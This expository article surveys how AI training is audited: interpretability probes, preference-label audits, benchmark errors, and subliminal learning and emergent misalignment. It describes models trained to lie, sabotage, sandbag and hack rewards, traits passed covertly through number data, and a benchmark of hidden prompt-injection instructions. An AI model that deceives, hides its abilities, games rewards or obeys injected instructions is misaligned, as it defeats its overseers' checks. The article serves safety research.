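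Interpretability tools can give an auditor a specific suspicion to test. For a question about an Asian patient, one internal readout listed words such as "minimal" and "minimizing" close to the mention of the patient's race. An auditor could follow this up by changing the patient's race and asking again. But on the same question, the readout from a second model with the same bias and less medical knowledge showed only the reference to race. Success in these games therefore depends partly on how much general ability a model keeps when researchers plant the fault.

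The diagnostic bias is harder to judge because rheumatoid arthritis is more common in women, and a good model should take that into account. To tell whether a model links "woman" to the disease too strongly, an inspector would need to know how common the disease is among women and men with the same symptoms. Wang, Bau and Wallace knew that their models were wrong because they had written the biased answers themselves.

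The experiments by Goyal and colleagues also suggest that the value of internal access depends on what the auditor is trying to measure. For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, adding internal access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while adding queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor's network was large enough. The difference in treatment is the difference between the classifier's average outputs for the two groups, so the outputs already contain everything the auditor needs.

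Examining the model's internals helped much more with detecting lies. Goyal and colleagues counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average results for four language models were roughly as follows.

| What the auditor could read | 100 example conversations | 3,000 example conversations |
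|---|---|---|
| The reply and its word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one layer of activations | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Probes trained on 100 examples with one layer included did slightly better than probes trained on 3,000 examples without it. However, the probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With all the data and every available layer, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where the model changed its usual answer after a user revealed a harmful purpose, probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More examples often made this transfer worse, perhaps because the probes had learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie rather than lying in general. A probe that recognises only those effects would be poor protection against falsehoods learned through reward, since no such instruction is present.

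### Searching for a fault that somebody planted

Auditors in these games usually know that the model has a fault, and the scoring ignores false alarms. Suppose a company applies AuditBench's procedure to 50 models, one of which has a hidden behaviour. The agent makes 500 guesses in total. With the best tool, there is a 58% chance that at least one guess describes the real behaviour, and someone would still have to pick out any correct guess from the hundreds of wrong ones.

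Anthropic made a more realistic test by including models with no planted fault. It gave an auditor two ordinary models and three that had learned to sabotage work inside the company, for example by deleting data. Working with an AI agent, the auditor had to predict which models had learned sabotage. The test covered only basic cases, however, because Anthropic had not trained those models to hide what they were doing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team did prepare models to hide their abilities. White-box probes showed promise, but the auditors had trouble knowing when to trust them.

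The games also define in advance what counts as a fault, which is a more serious limitation here. AuditBench does this with a list of 14 behaviours. One is flattering the user "in a sensible and appropriate way", and agents reliably found it by chatting with the model. OpenAI's staff could have found the flattery in GPT-4o just as easily if they had tested for it. Another is concern for animal welfare so strong that the model withholds information from users who might harm animals, which some people would consider an improvement.

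An auditing agent given the hospital cost score would have had nothing odd to report, because the score predicted spending as its developers intended. AuditBench's success rates measure how well auditors find concealed behaviour, so they don't apply to a failure where the behaviour is visible but the auditor lacks a standard for judging it.

### What a model may know despite its labels

The best argument for interpretability is that a language model may itself contain a standard for judging its training labels. Its pretraining data includes a great deal about flattery, fraud and bad medical advice. If a hurried judge later approves a flattering answer, training rewards the answer as good, but the network may still represent it as flattering. An inspector could then find evidence against the label in the model trained on it. Sharkey and colleagues give a small example of this, in which a latent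 tracked grammatical sentences better than the official labels did.

OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment provides stronger evidence. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions from a single field, such as health or car maintenance. The resulting models also misbehaved on questions far outside that field. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ten ways to make money quickly. Models trained on correct answers to the same questions did not misbehave in this way.

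The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They picked the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most on a set of test questions and steered the original model with each. In ordinary text, the latent with the strongest effect responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the study.

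This latent also became more active before the usual tests detected misalignment. The researchers mixed good and bad examples in different proportions and measured how many answers were malicious. With health advice, the tests detected misalignment only once 25% of the examples were bad, and with computer code only at 75%. The toxic persona latent was noticeably more active at 5%, when the tests still found no malicious answers. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive.

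A developer who saw this latent rise during training would have good reason to recheck the labels, even without knowing which were wrong, so a model's internals can provide evidence of a failure outside it. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests building an early-warning system from such features. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that other features become weaker in the misaligned models and that strengthening some of them can restore good behaviour. A warning system would therefore have to track falls as well as rises.

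Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, could produce it easily and were comparing models before and after a short period of fine-tuning. When they ranked latents without using the misalignment questions, the important ones were still in the top 100, but the researchers don't know how well a search would work if nobody could name the misbehaviour to test each candidate for.

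Other researchers have looked for the same kind of knowledge in models that learn to cheat. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes showing a model the same finished solutions at many points during training and recording its activations just before it judges them. Since the solutions stay the same, any change must come from the model. This could reveal whether a faulty reward has altered the model's assessment of cheating or has only made it cheat more. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) looks for signs of cheating while the model writes. Its monitor learns from one model trained only on examples of reward hacking and another trained on none, and is then applied to models trained on mixtures. Both methods require known examples of cheating, and the first also requires copies of the model from earlier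 in training.

A reward model is a network, so an auditor could check whether it represents an answer as flattering while giving it a high score. Shapira and colleagues found the bias towards agreement in public reward models from the models' scores alone. Internal evidence might help explain such a bias, but the auditor would need access to the reward model as well as the trained model.

The argument fails for a model trained only on the records for its task. The pneumonia models were trained only on hospital records in which asthma was associated with survival, so nothing in their weights contradicts that pattern. The hospital cost score had the same limitation. A language model trained on medical textbooks might represent asthma as a danger, but it would have no information on whether a particular hospital sends patients with asthma to intensive care unless its training text included that.

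A language model's knowledge can also contain the same mistakes as its labels. If the doctors who labelled the data shared a false belief with most of the doctors who wrote the training text, inspecting the model's internals may seem to confirm the error.

### Traces of the training data

A model's activations can also preserve signs of what it was trained on. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated passages and calculated the average difference at each of the first five positions:

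δⱼ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before), at position j.

They then translated each difference into related words, and also added the difference to the activations while the fine-tuned model answered ordinary questions. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the words were culinary and the answers read like a baking manual, even when the question was about something else. For a model that had learned a preference for cats from only lists of numbers, the results were about cats.

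An AI agent with these results identified the general subject or purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, after asking at most five questions. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no internal evidence did so for 39%. This advantage is much larger than the one white-box tools had in AuditBench, but it depends on having the earlier version of the model.

The advantage shrinks when training is more varied. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a kind of overfitting. If every example concerns baking, the model can reduce its errors by always leaning slightly towards baking. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, roughly the grade for naming the subject. The mixing sometimes also made the model learn the false facts less well, but broad training of the kind that produces a chatbot left little or no readable trace even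 without this side effect. Developers usually train on many kinds of data and many rewards together, so OpenAI's Nerdy reward would probably have left a much fainter trace than the planted facts.

An auditor can also identify the subject of the training data without learning that the data were wrong. The agent concluded from the baking model's activations that the model had been trained on technical culinary instructions. One of the false facts in that training was that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. An auditor could learn from the model that it had picked up this advice, but would need outside evidence, such as a cookbook or a baking test, to find out that the advice was bad.

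### One layer among several

Interpretability tools miss things and explain only part of what a network does. If an inspector finds no mechanism for deception, there may be none, or it may be in the part that the tools failed to capture. People who are hopeful about interpretability often argue that a deceptive AI could write whatever its overseers wanted to read, but that faking the computations behind its words would be much harder. Neel Nanda, who advised on the study by Minder and colleagues, used to see this as a reason to expect very reliable safeguards from interpretability. In 2025 he argued that it holds the two methods to different standards, counting the serious flaws of behavioural tests but not the gaps in interpretability.

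Nanda therefore recommends using interpretability as one layer of protection among several. Its value depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the other layers. Suppose a behavioural test and an internal test each miss 30% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 9%, but if both miss the same models, the second test adds nothing. The early rise of the toxic persona and the suspicions that Mythos Preview did not write down are good signs that internal evidence can reveal what other methods miss. However, the best black-box tools did better than any white-box tool in AuditBench, which supports Nanda's caution.

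Nanda also thought that reading a model's chain of thought was probably an easier way to protect against these failures. The UK's AI Security Institute has since found signs that models are becoming harder to monitor. This makes an independent safeguard such as interpretability more valuable, but it doesn't make interpretability more reliable.

Someone who finds a fault in a model's internals still has to convince other people. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that this will rarely work without bad behaviour that people can understand. A company is unlikely to withdraw a profitable model because a deception probe gave a high reading, especially if nobody can say what harm the model has done. AuditBench gives a good reason for such doubts, because its honesty tool produced apparent confessions from models that did not have the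 behaviour they described.

Redwood Research still sees several uses for internal evidence. It can lead researchers to an input on which the model does something plainly harmful, as the autoencoder led AuditBench's agent to ask about regulation. It can help show whether an act of sabotage was deliberate or accidental. Staff who believe the evidence can take more precautions even if their colleagues aren't persuaded, and a company could commit in advance to acting on a particular result. The search for a harmful input needs some restraint, though, because with enough effort researchers might make almost any model look misaligned.

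## How are labels and preference data audited?

Evidence inside a model can give a developer reason to recheck its labels, as the toxic persona latent did, but somebody still has to examine the labels themselves. Auditors often start by checking whether the raters who supplied them agree. Disagreement reveals noise, or errors that vary between raters, but not a bias that all the raters share, because a shared bias shifts their labels in the same direction.

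### Agreement and its limits

Two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of answers, and each prefers answer A half the time. By chance they would agree on 50 pairs. If they agree on 75, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

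A low kappa is a clear warning that labels depend heavily on which judge produced them. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran two AI judges with the same instructions on AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline to answer questions that have no good answer. One judge decided the model had failed to decline in 97.3% of cases, and the other in 47.3%. The judges agreed on half the cases, but they would have agreed on 47% by chance, so kappa was only 0.05.

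A high kappa is harder to interpret, because raters can agree through a shared bias. If two raters each independently choose the more flattering answer 90% of the time, whatever its quality, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. If the flattering answer is A in half the pairs and B in the other half, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. Two raters who each choose the more accurate answer 90% of the time would also have a kappa of 0.64.

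Adding raters doesn't remove a bias they all share. Suppose people score answers out of 10, flattery adds 1 point to everyone's score, and each person's score also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2. The noise in the average of n scores is 2/√n, and the typical total error is √(1 + 4/n), which stays above 1 however many raters are added.

| Raters per answer | Noise left in the average | Shared bias | Typical total error |
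|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.02 |

Majority votes can make a shared bias worse. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing a flattering answer over a better one, a majority of 101 raters will choose the flattering answer about 98% of the time.

### Checking labels against something else

The most direct remedy is to have experts relabel a random sample. If 5% of a dataset's 160,000 labels are wrong, experts who relabel 400 will find about 20 errors and can estimate the error rate to within about 2 percentage points. But the other 7,980 or so errors stay in the data. Experts can also share the original raters' bias, as may have happened with the specialists who estimated coma patients' chances of recovery.

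Auditors can avoid that problem by checking labels against a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. Researchers found the flaw in the hospital cost score by comparing it with patients' blood tests and diagnoses. For preference data, an auditor might run the code that a rater approved or look up the sources that an answer cites. No such measure exists for some qualities, such as whether a reply to a grieving person was kind.

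### Labels that clash with their neighbours

Another approach uses the dataset to search for its own errors. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) applied it to HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. The Shapley value credits each member of a group with its average contribution across all possible subgroups. Computing this exactly for training data would mean retraining a model on every possible subset, so the paper measured only the effect of each example on its own.

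For each pair of answers, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They then asked a language model which answer people had preferred, first with no example and then with one neighbour and its label shown as an example. The neighbour's influence is

log P(recorded choice | neighbour, prompt) − log P(recorded choice | prompt).

If a neighbour cuts the probability of the recorded choice from 50% to 20%, its influence is log(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92, which suggests the two labels follow different standards. The researchers averaged the influence of all 15 neighbours, compared the result with the neighbours' own averages, and flagged the 8,500 pairs with the most extreme values. Very high values were also suspicious, because they usually meant the model had assigned the recorded choice a very low probability before it was given any examples.

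Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most. It judged the flagged label to be the wrong one in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% for pairs chosen at random. One example from a similar audit of the dataset's test questions involved a user who had been drinking and asked about driving home. The rater had preferred an answer that suggested trying to drive as a test over one that advised against driving drunk and offered to call a taxi.

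The researchers repaired the training data by flipping 2,890 inverted preferences and deleting 974 pairs in which they considered neither label sound. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the repaired data using direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They also trained copies of the model on three other versions of the data, then measured how often each trained model ranked the human-preferred answer above the other.

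| Training data | Pairs | Accuracy on the original test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 160,490 | 68.45% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 156,660 | 68.76% |
| Flagged pairs deleted, without asking Gemini | 152,146 | 68.79% |
| Confirmed errors flipped or deleted | 159,516 | 68.96% |

(The researchers exempted a few pairs on rare topics from deletion.)

### What a gain of half a point means

The best version gained 0.51 percentage points, or about 44 of 8,535 test pairs. This may overstate the improvement. A second training run on the repaired data, with an earlier release of the training software, reached only 68.55%. When Song and colleagues continued training from a shared starting point with five random seeds for each version, the repaired data raised the score on a corrected test set by an average of 0.15 points.

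As expected, the benefit was clearer on the 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed. The five repaired runs averaged 71.9% on these pairs and the five unrepaired runs 68.3%, and every repaired run beat every unrepaired one. This is reasonable evidence that the model learned something from the repairs, though Gemini chose both the repairs and the corrected test labels.

We should expect a small average gain from removing scattered errors. The repairs affected 2.4% of the pairs, and a model that sees 95 similar pairs labelled correctly and 5 labelled wrongly will usually still learn the right preference. Many errors may also remain. If Gemini flagged 14.9% of all the labels as wrong, as it did in the random sample, that would be about 24,000 labels, several times as many as the audit changed.

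The method can't establish that the labels are nearly sound, because it flags labels that conflict with their neighbours, and a bias that every rater shares produces no conflict. If every rater had preferred flattery, each flattering choice would make the others look more normal.

The accuracy figure has the same limitation because the test labels came from the same data-collection process. Suppose raters choose a longer but worse answer in 10% of pairs, in both the training and test data, and choose correctly in the rest. A model that copies the raters perfectly will score 100%, while one that always picks the better answer will score 90%. If an audit removed this bias from the training data, the model would therefore appear to get worse.

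### Describing what a dataset rewards

An auditor can look for a shared bias by examining what the preferred answers have in common. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does this by reversing constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write a list of principles and a model uses them to judge answers. The inverse method starts from the judgements and searches for a short list of principles that would reproduce as many of them as possible.

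Their method shows a language model one pair of outputs at a time, along with the recorded choice, and prompts it for principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. It then tests how well each principle predicts the recorded choices, and discards those that predict badly or rarely apply.

As a test, the researchers reversed the labels in a dataset so that the worse answers counted as better. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels when it used its own judgement. With principles extracted from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the labels on pairs it had not seen.

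In about 13,000 real preferences, the method found several rater habits that were probably not in the instructions. In two of the three datasets, raters chose the "overly lengthy" answer about 57% of the time. In one of them, PRISM, they chose answers with numbered lists 72% of the time, although that principle applied to only 18% of pairs. Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle may match the choices without being the reason for them, and that quite different lists of principles can fit the same data equally well.

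In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for differences between answers before considering which one won. They convert each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then learns 32 recurring differences, of which about four are active for any pair, and a language model describes each difference in words. Finally, the researchers estimate how much each difference changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

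| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

These features seem to capture something real about raters' preferences. Some raters in the Community Alignment dataset wrote down their reasons, which the method did not use. About 60% of those reasons matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for random features.

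The table also shows why mixing datasets can be risky. Raters in HH-RLHF wanted the model to refuse unethical requests, while LMArena's users voted against refusals more strongly than against anything else, often in favour of toxic content. When the researchers relabelled the harmful LMArena examples, safety on a standard benchmark for reward models improved by 37%, with no loss in overall performance. We can't compare this gain directly with the half-point gain on HH-RLHF because the measures differ, but it suggests that correcting one consistent preference can matter much more than correcting thousands of scattered mistakes.

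Someone has to decide which preferences are faults. People who vote against advice about sustainability may be biased against it, or may have asked for a cheap hotel. The features also describe the preferences incompletely, achieving about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness, so their method would probably miss a habit of approving confident falsehoods. Summaries of content also can't identify harmful training data when the harm isn't visible in the content.

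### Errors in the tests of alignment

Developers use labelled benchmarks to decide whether a model is sycophantic, deceptive or easy to hijack, so wrong labels can hide a failure or suggest one that doesn't exist. Guo and colleagues checked 44 such benchmarks, covering ten kinds of failure, with Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for the answers to preset questions about a text. They then read cases where Jev's answer differed from the official label.

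The Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. For example, a model asked whether a message is hateful may find an instruction in the message to check for spam instead. The benchmark counts a failure only if the model follows the hidden instruction and answers the spam question correctly, so a model could look more secure because it is worse at spotting spam. In 83 of 89 answers labelled as safe, the model had followed the hidden instruction but answered incorrectly.

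Jev seemed to do far worse than chance on this benchmark, scoring 0.231. When the researchers changed the label to whether the model had followed the hidden instruction, the same answers from Jev scored 0.975.

One part of SycophancyEval has a similar fault. It is supposed to measure whether a model defers to the user's opinion, but its label records whether the answer is wrong. The small model in the study got 44 of 50 questions wrong when the user had expressed no opinion, so most of the errors counted as sycophancy occurred because the model didn't know the answer. In another part of the benchmark, an AI judge was meant to flag feedback that contained no criticism of the user's argument, but in 15 of the 30 flagged replies, the first sentence mentioned a flaw in the argument.

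The software for a gender bias test searched for the text "MALE_MORE", which also occurs inside "FEMALE_MORE", so it recorded the wrong direction of bias in 65 of 79 cases. The bug didn't change the total number of biased cases, which may be why nobody noticed it.

Eight of the 44 benchmarks had a problem that could change the label. Four of these were based on text adventure games, and their labels depended on annotations about an action's consequences that Jev wasn't given, so they are weaker evidence of an error in the benchmark. The audit also relied on a single reader to classify 311 disagreements. That reader judged Jev to be wrong in about a quarter of them, or 35% when the two benchmarks that dominated the sample are excluded. A confident disagreement is therefore a good reason to read a case, but not enough to change its label automatically.

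### When an AI judge shares the bias

Both the HH-RLHF audit and the tools that summarise preferences rely on AI judges, which have usually been trained on human preferences themselves. The judges may therefore favour the behaviour an auditor wants to remove.

This is a serious objection, and the audits provide some evidence for it. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo principles that contradicted its usual preferences, it applied them no better than chance, so a judge model's preferences can evidently override its instructions. GPT-4o was able to apply the principles.

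Using several judges helps less than it seems to. Song and colleagues also consulted models from Meta and Anthropic on the HH-RLHF test data. Any two of the three judges agreed on 60–68% of pairs, but chance would produce agreement on 53–57%, given how often each reported an error, so kappa was no higher than about 0.3. All three found an error in the same label only 38 times. Three other models, asked which answer was better, rejected 87–95% of those labels, but the researchers acknowledge that this may partly reflect assumptions that language models share.

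They point out that deleting every flagged pair, without asking any judge, recovered much of the gain. This only partly answers the objection, because a language model's probabilities determined which pairs were flagged, so labels that language models rate as unlikely were more likely to be included. Even among flagged labels that Gemini had cleared, the three models rejected 53–61%, compared with 35–39% across the whole test set.

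Comparing a judge's verdicts with people's is a better check. In the StrongREJECT dataset, five people rated how far each of 1,360 answers complied with a harmful request. Jev's agreement with them had a kappa of 0.809, compared with 0.811 for the benchmark's usual AI judge. But on answers written by GPT-3.5, Jev's kappa fell to 0.668, while the other judge's was 0.790. A judge can agree well with people overall and still be weak on one kind of answer, so the comparison has to include the cases where the auditor suspects a bias.

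If people share the judge's bias, their agreement with it proves little. A second judge with different evidence is then more useful to the auditor than one from a different company. Song and colleagues found an answer in another dataset that listed academic sources they could not verify and had received top marks for helpfulness. A second model reading the same answer might also rate it highly, but a search for the papers would show whether they exist. To test for flattery, an auditor could reverse the opinion stated in the user's question, keep the answers the same, and see whether the judge's preference reverses too.

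### What pairs of answers leave out

Even perfect labels describe only the answers in the dataset. If both answers in every pair refuse a request, the data can't show whether people wanted a refusal. The raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instructions, but Movva and colleagues found that the PRISM answers differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question, while the Community Alignment answers differed more in content. The way developers generated the answers therefore limited what they could learn from the raters.

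Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, identifies a further gap between the dataset and the model in use. Preference data contain fixed answers, whereas a deployed model chooses among all the answers it could write. We can write the two distributions as

Q(x, y) = ρ(x) q(y | x) and P(x, y) = ρ(x) π(y | x),

where ρ(x) is how often prompt x occurs, q describes the answers in the dataset and π describes the answers the model writes. An audit of the dataset estimates harm under Q, but users experience P.

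Suppose a dataset includes an ambiguous request, like the one for a spreadsheet macro that ended up deleting entire rows. One answer asks what the user meant, the other guesses, and raters prefer the one that asks. Two models might both rank that pair correctly, yet in use one might ask for clarification 90% of the time and the other only 10%, because ranking a clarifying question highly is different from writing one. If guessing counts as the failure, half the dataset's answers fail, while the two models fail 10% and 90% of the time, respectively.

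Razeghi proves that the gap between the two measures of harm can't exceed 2L × TV(P, Q), where L is the greatest possible harm from one answer and TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of outcomes. For the second model, TV is 0.4 and L is 1, so the limit is 0.8. The actual gap is 0.4. The bound is reassuring only if the model writes answers much like those in the dataset, which an auditor can't know without running the model.

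The data are also a poor record of how raters weighed one principle against another. Razeghi draws on work by Buyl and colleagues, who sorted preference data into cases where the stated principles agree, cases where they conflict and cases where none of them settles the choice. A large portion fell into the last two groups. When helpfulness favours one answer and caution the other, the label records which answer the rater preferred but not why. With enough such cases, an auditor can count how often raters chose the more helpful answer. That count still doesn't show how often the trained model will put helpfulness first, especially in a long conversation where its earlier replies affect what the user asks next. Measuring that requires having the model write its own answers to realistic requests and counting how often it does so.

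## Can training data look harmless and still misalign a model?

Audits of preference data check what the examples contain, so they can miss a fault that readers can't see. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a language model could pass on a preference for owls to another model through lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published a later version of their study in April 2026. In another effect, emergent misalignment, a narrow fault in the examples can make a model misbehave much more widely, so readers who spot the fault may still underestimate its effect.

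### A preference passed on through numbers

The experiment uses two copies of the same model. Researchers give one copy, the teacher, a trait, usually through a system prompt. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." The teacher then continues sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550", and software discards any reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the remaining replies without the system prompt. They then ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

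In the original experiment, students of a teacher model that favoured owls mentioned owls more than 60% of the time, against a baseline of about 12%, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Cloud and colleagues also used a misaligned teacher and removed numbers with negative associations from its output. Its students still gave harmful answers, according to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary, *人工知能:LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない*. The researchers acknowledge that traits such as a favourite animal are simple, and that further study is needed on how more complex traits transfer.

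The effect also occurs with data other than numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed from teacher to student in all eight new kinds of task it tested. The paper compares these students with others trained on data from a teacher with a neutral prompt, which rules out fine-tuning on any such data as the cause of the preference.

Cloud and colleagues also checked whether the numbers contained a readable message. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that language models acting as judges could not identify the trait from the data, and neither could a model given the data as examples in its prompt. Shuffling the numbers within the replies destroyed the effect.

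Hadley and Gultepe then tested whether the numbers reflected meaningful associations. For example, a teacher that likes cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights of both copies, which should have weakened any such association. Instead, the students' preferences shifted 1.9 times as much in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as much in a Llama model. The signal therefore seems to depend largely on accidental connections inside a particular network, which a reader cannot learn from the data.

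### Why imitation transmits a trait

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let the vector g measure how much each weight affects a model's preference for cats, and let j measure how much each weight affects its tendency to write 7 after a certain list of numbers. The teacher starts with the same weights as the student, and a small training step of size ε towards preferring cats changes them by εg. This changes the teacher's tendency to write 7 by ε(j·g), which is positive if the weight changes that increase the preference for cats also produce more 7s, and negative if they produce fewer.

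The student now takes a step of size η towards writing 7 as often as the teacher does. This changes its weights by ηε(j·g)j, so its liking for cats changes by

g · [ηε(j·g)j] = ηε(j·g)².

Because the square of j·g can't be negative, copying the teacher makes the student like cats more, or leaves its preference unchanged if j·g is zero, whether the teacher writes more 7s or fewer.

Cloud and colleagues' theorem covers many outputs at once. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, θ_T the teacher's weights after its step, and J the matrix that records how each weight affects each output. To a first approximation, the student's step is ηJᵀJ(θ_T − θ₀). Its dot product with the teacher's own change is

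η‖J(θ_T − θ₀)‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves towards the teacher unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs being copied. The inputs can be anything, including random noise.

The result doesn't hold when the student starts from a different network, because that network has its own vectors g′ and j′. Copying the teacher changes this student's liking for cats by ηε(j·g)(j′·g′), which may be negative. For example, if j·g is −0.2 and j′·g′ is 0.3, the teacher writes fewer 7s, and a student that learns to do the same will like cats less. Across many different numbers, we expect most of these effects to cancel out.

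The theorem assumes small steps and covers only the student's first one. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that the student will keep moving toward the teacher over a long training run, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared start. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a teacher whose preference for cats comes from a system prompt, since that teacher's weights are the same as the student's.

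In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher on the digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to copy only the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student was trained on no digit images, yet it classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

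On 78% of training steps, copying the spare outputs also moved the student very slightly towards reading digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each step, the student's accuracy at reading digits fell to 10%, but it copied the spare outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the theorem's explanation holds in a small network with a teacher whose weights have actually changed.

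### Disagreements about language models

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how subliminal learning works when the teacher has only a system prompt. The prompt shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and the student learns to shift its own activations in nearly the same direction. Removing that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the behaviour. For some animals, such as raccoons and frogs, adding the direction straight to the model didn't change its preferences, and preferences for those animals didn't transfer through numbers either.

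Hadley and Gultepe found this kind of shift only when they had created the teacher's preference by steering its activations. When they used a system prompt instead, students acquired the preference about as well or better, but without a matching shift. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. They used different models, and Blank and colleagues measured the teacher's and student's directions at the marker that opens a reply, while Hadley and Gultepe averaged over the reply itself.

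Researchers also disagree about which training methods allow transfer. Most of the experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a limited correction to them. The correction's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, so they called subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA.

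Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the comparison but chose the best learning rate for each rank. Transfer then fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on the same 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Penalising large weight changes and adding more distinct examples also strengthened transfer. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than low-rank training. Calling transfer an "artefact" therefore seems too dismissive, because developers often use these settings. An auditor who tests a dataset by training a student on it could also be falsely reassured if their training recipe differs from the developer's.

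Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary instructions instead of continuing number sequences, and its preference can pass to a student with a different base model. However, people and language models can often find subtle traces of the preference in those answers, and these traces may be why the answers affect other models.

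### Narrow examples and broad misconduct

In emergent misalignment, the fault in the training data may be easy to see. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on intentionally insecure code. According to Wang and colleagues, the resulting models gave malicious responses to unrelated prompts. A security expert could have found the flaws in the code, but would probably have expected the model to write bad code, not to give malicious advice about other subjects.

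Milder data can have a similar effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) lists unpopular tastes in art and music among the kinds of training data that have caused emergent misalignment. In one example, the model's response expresses "a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos". Someone checking the data for harmful content would have no reason to remove it.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tests content screening more directly. The researchers made datasets that taught a model false facts, in two versions with different wording, and only one version misaligned the model. They then used two AI classifiers to check samples of the data for harm.

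| Training data | Flagged by Llama Guard 4 | Flagged by a GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| False facts (the most-flagged dataset) | 2.25% | 1.25% |
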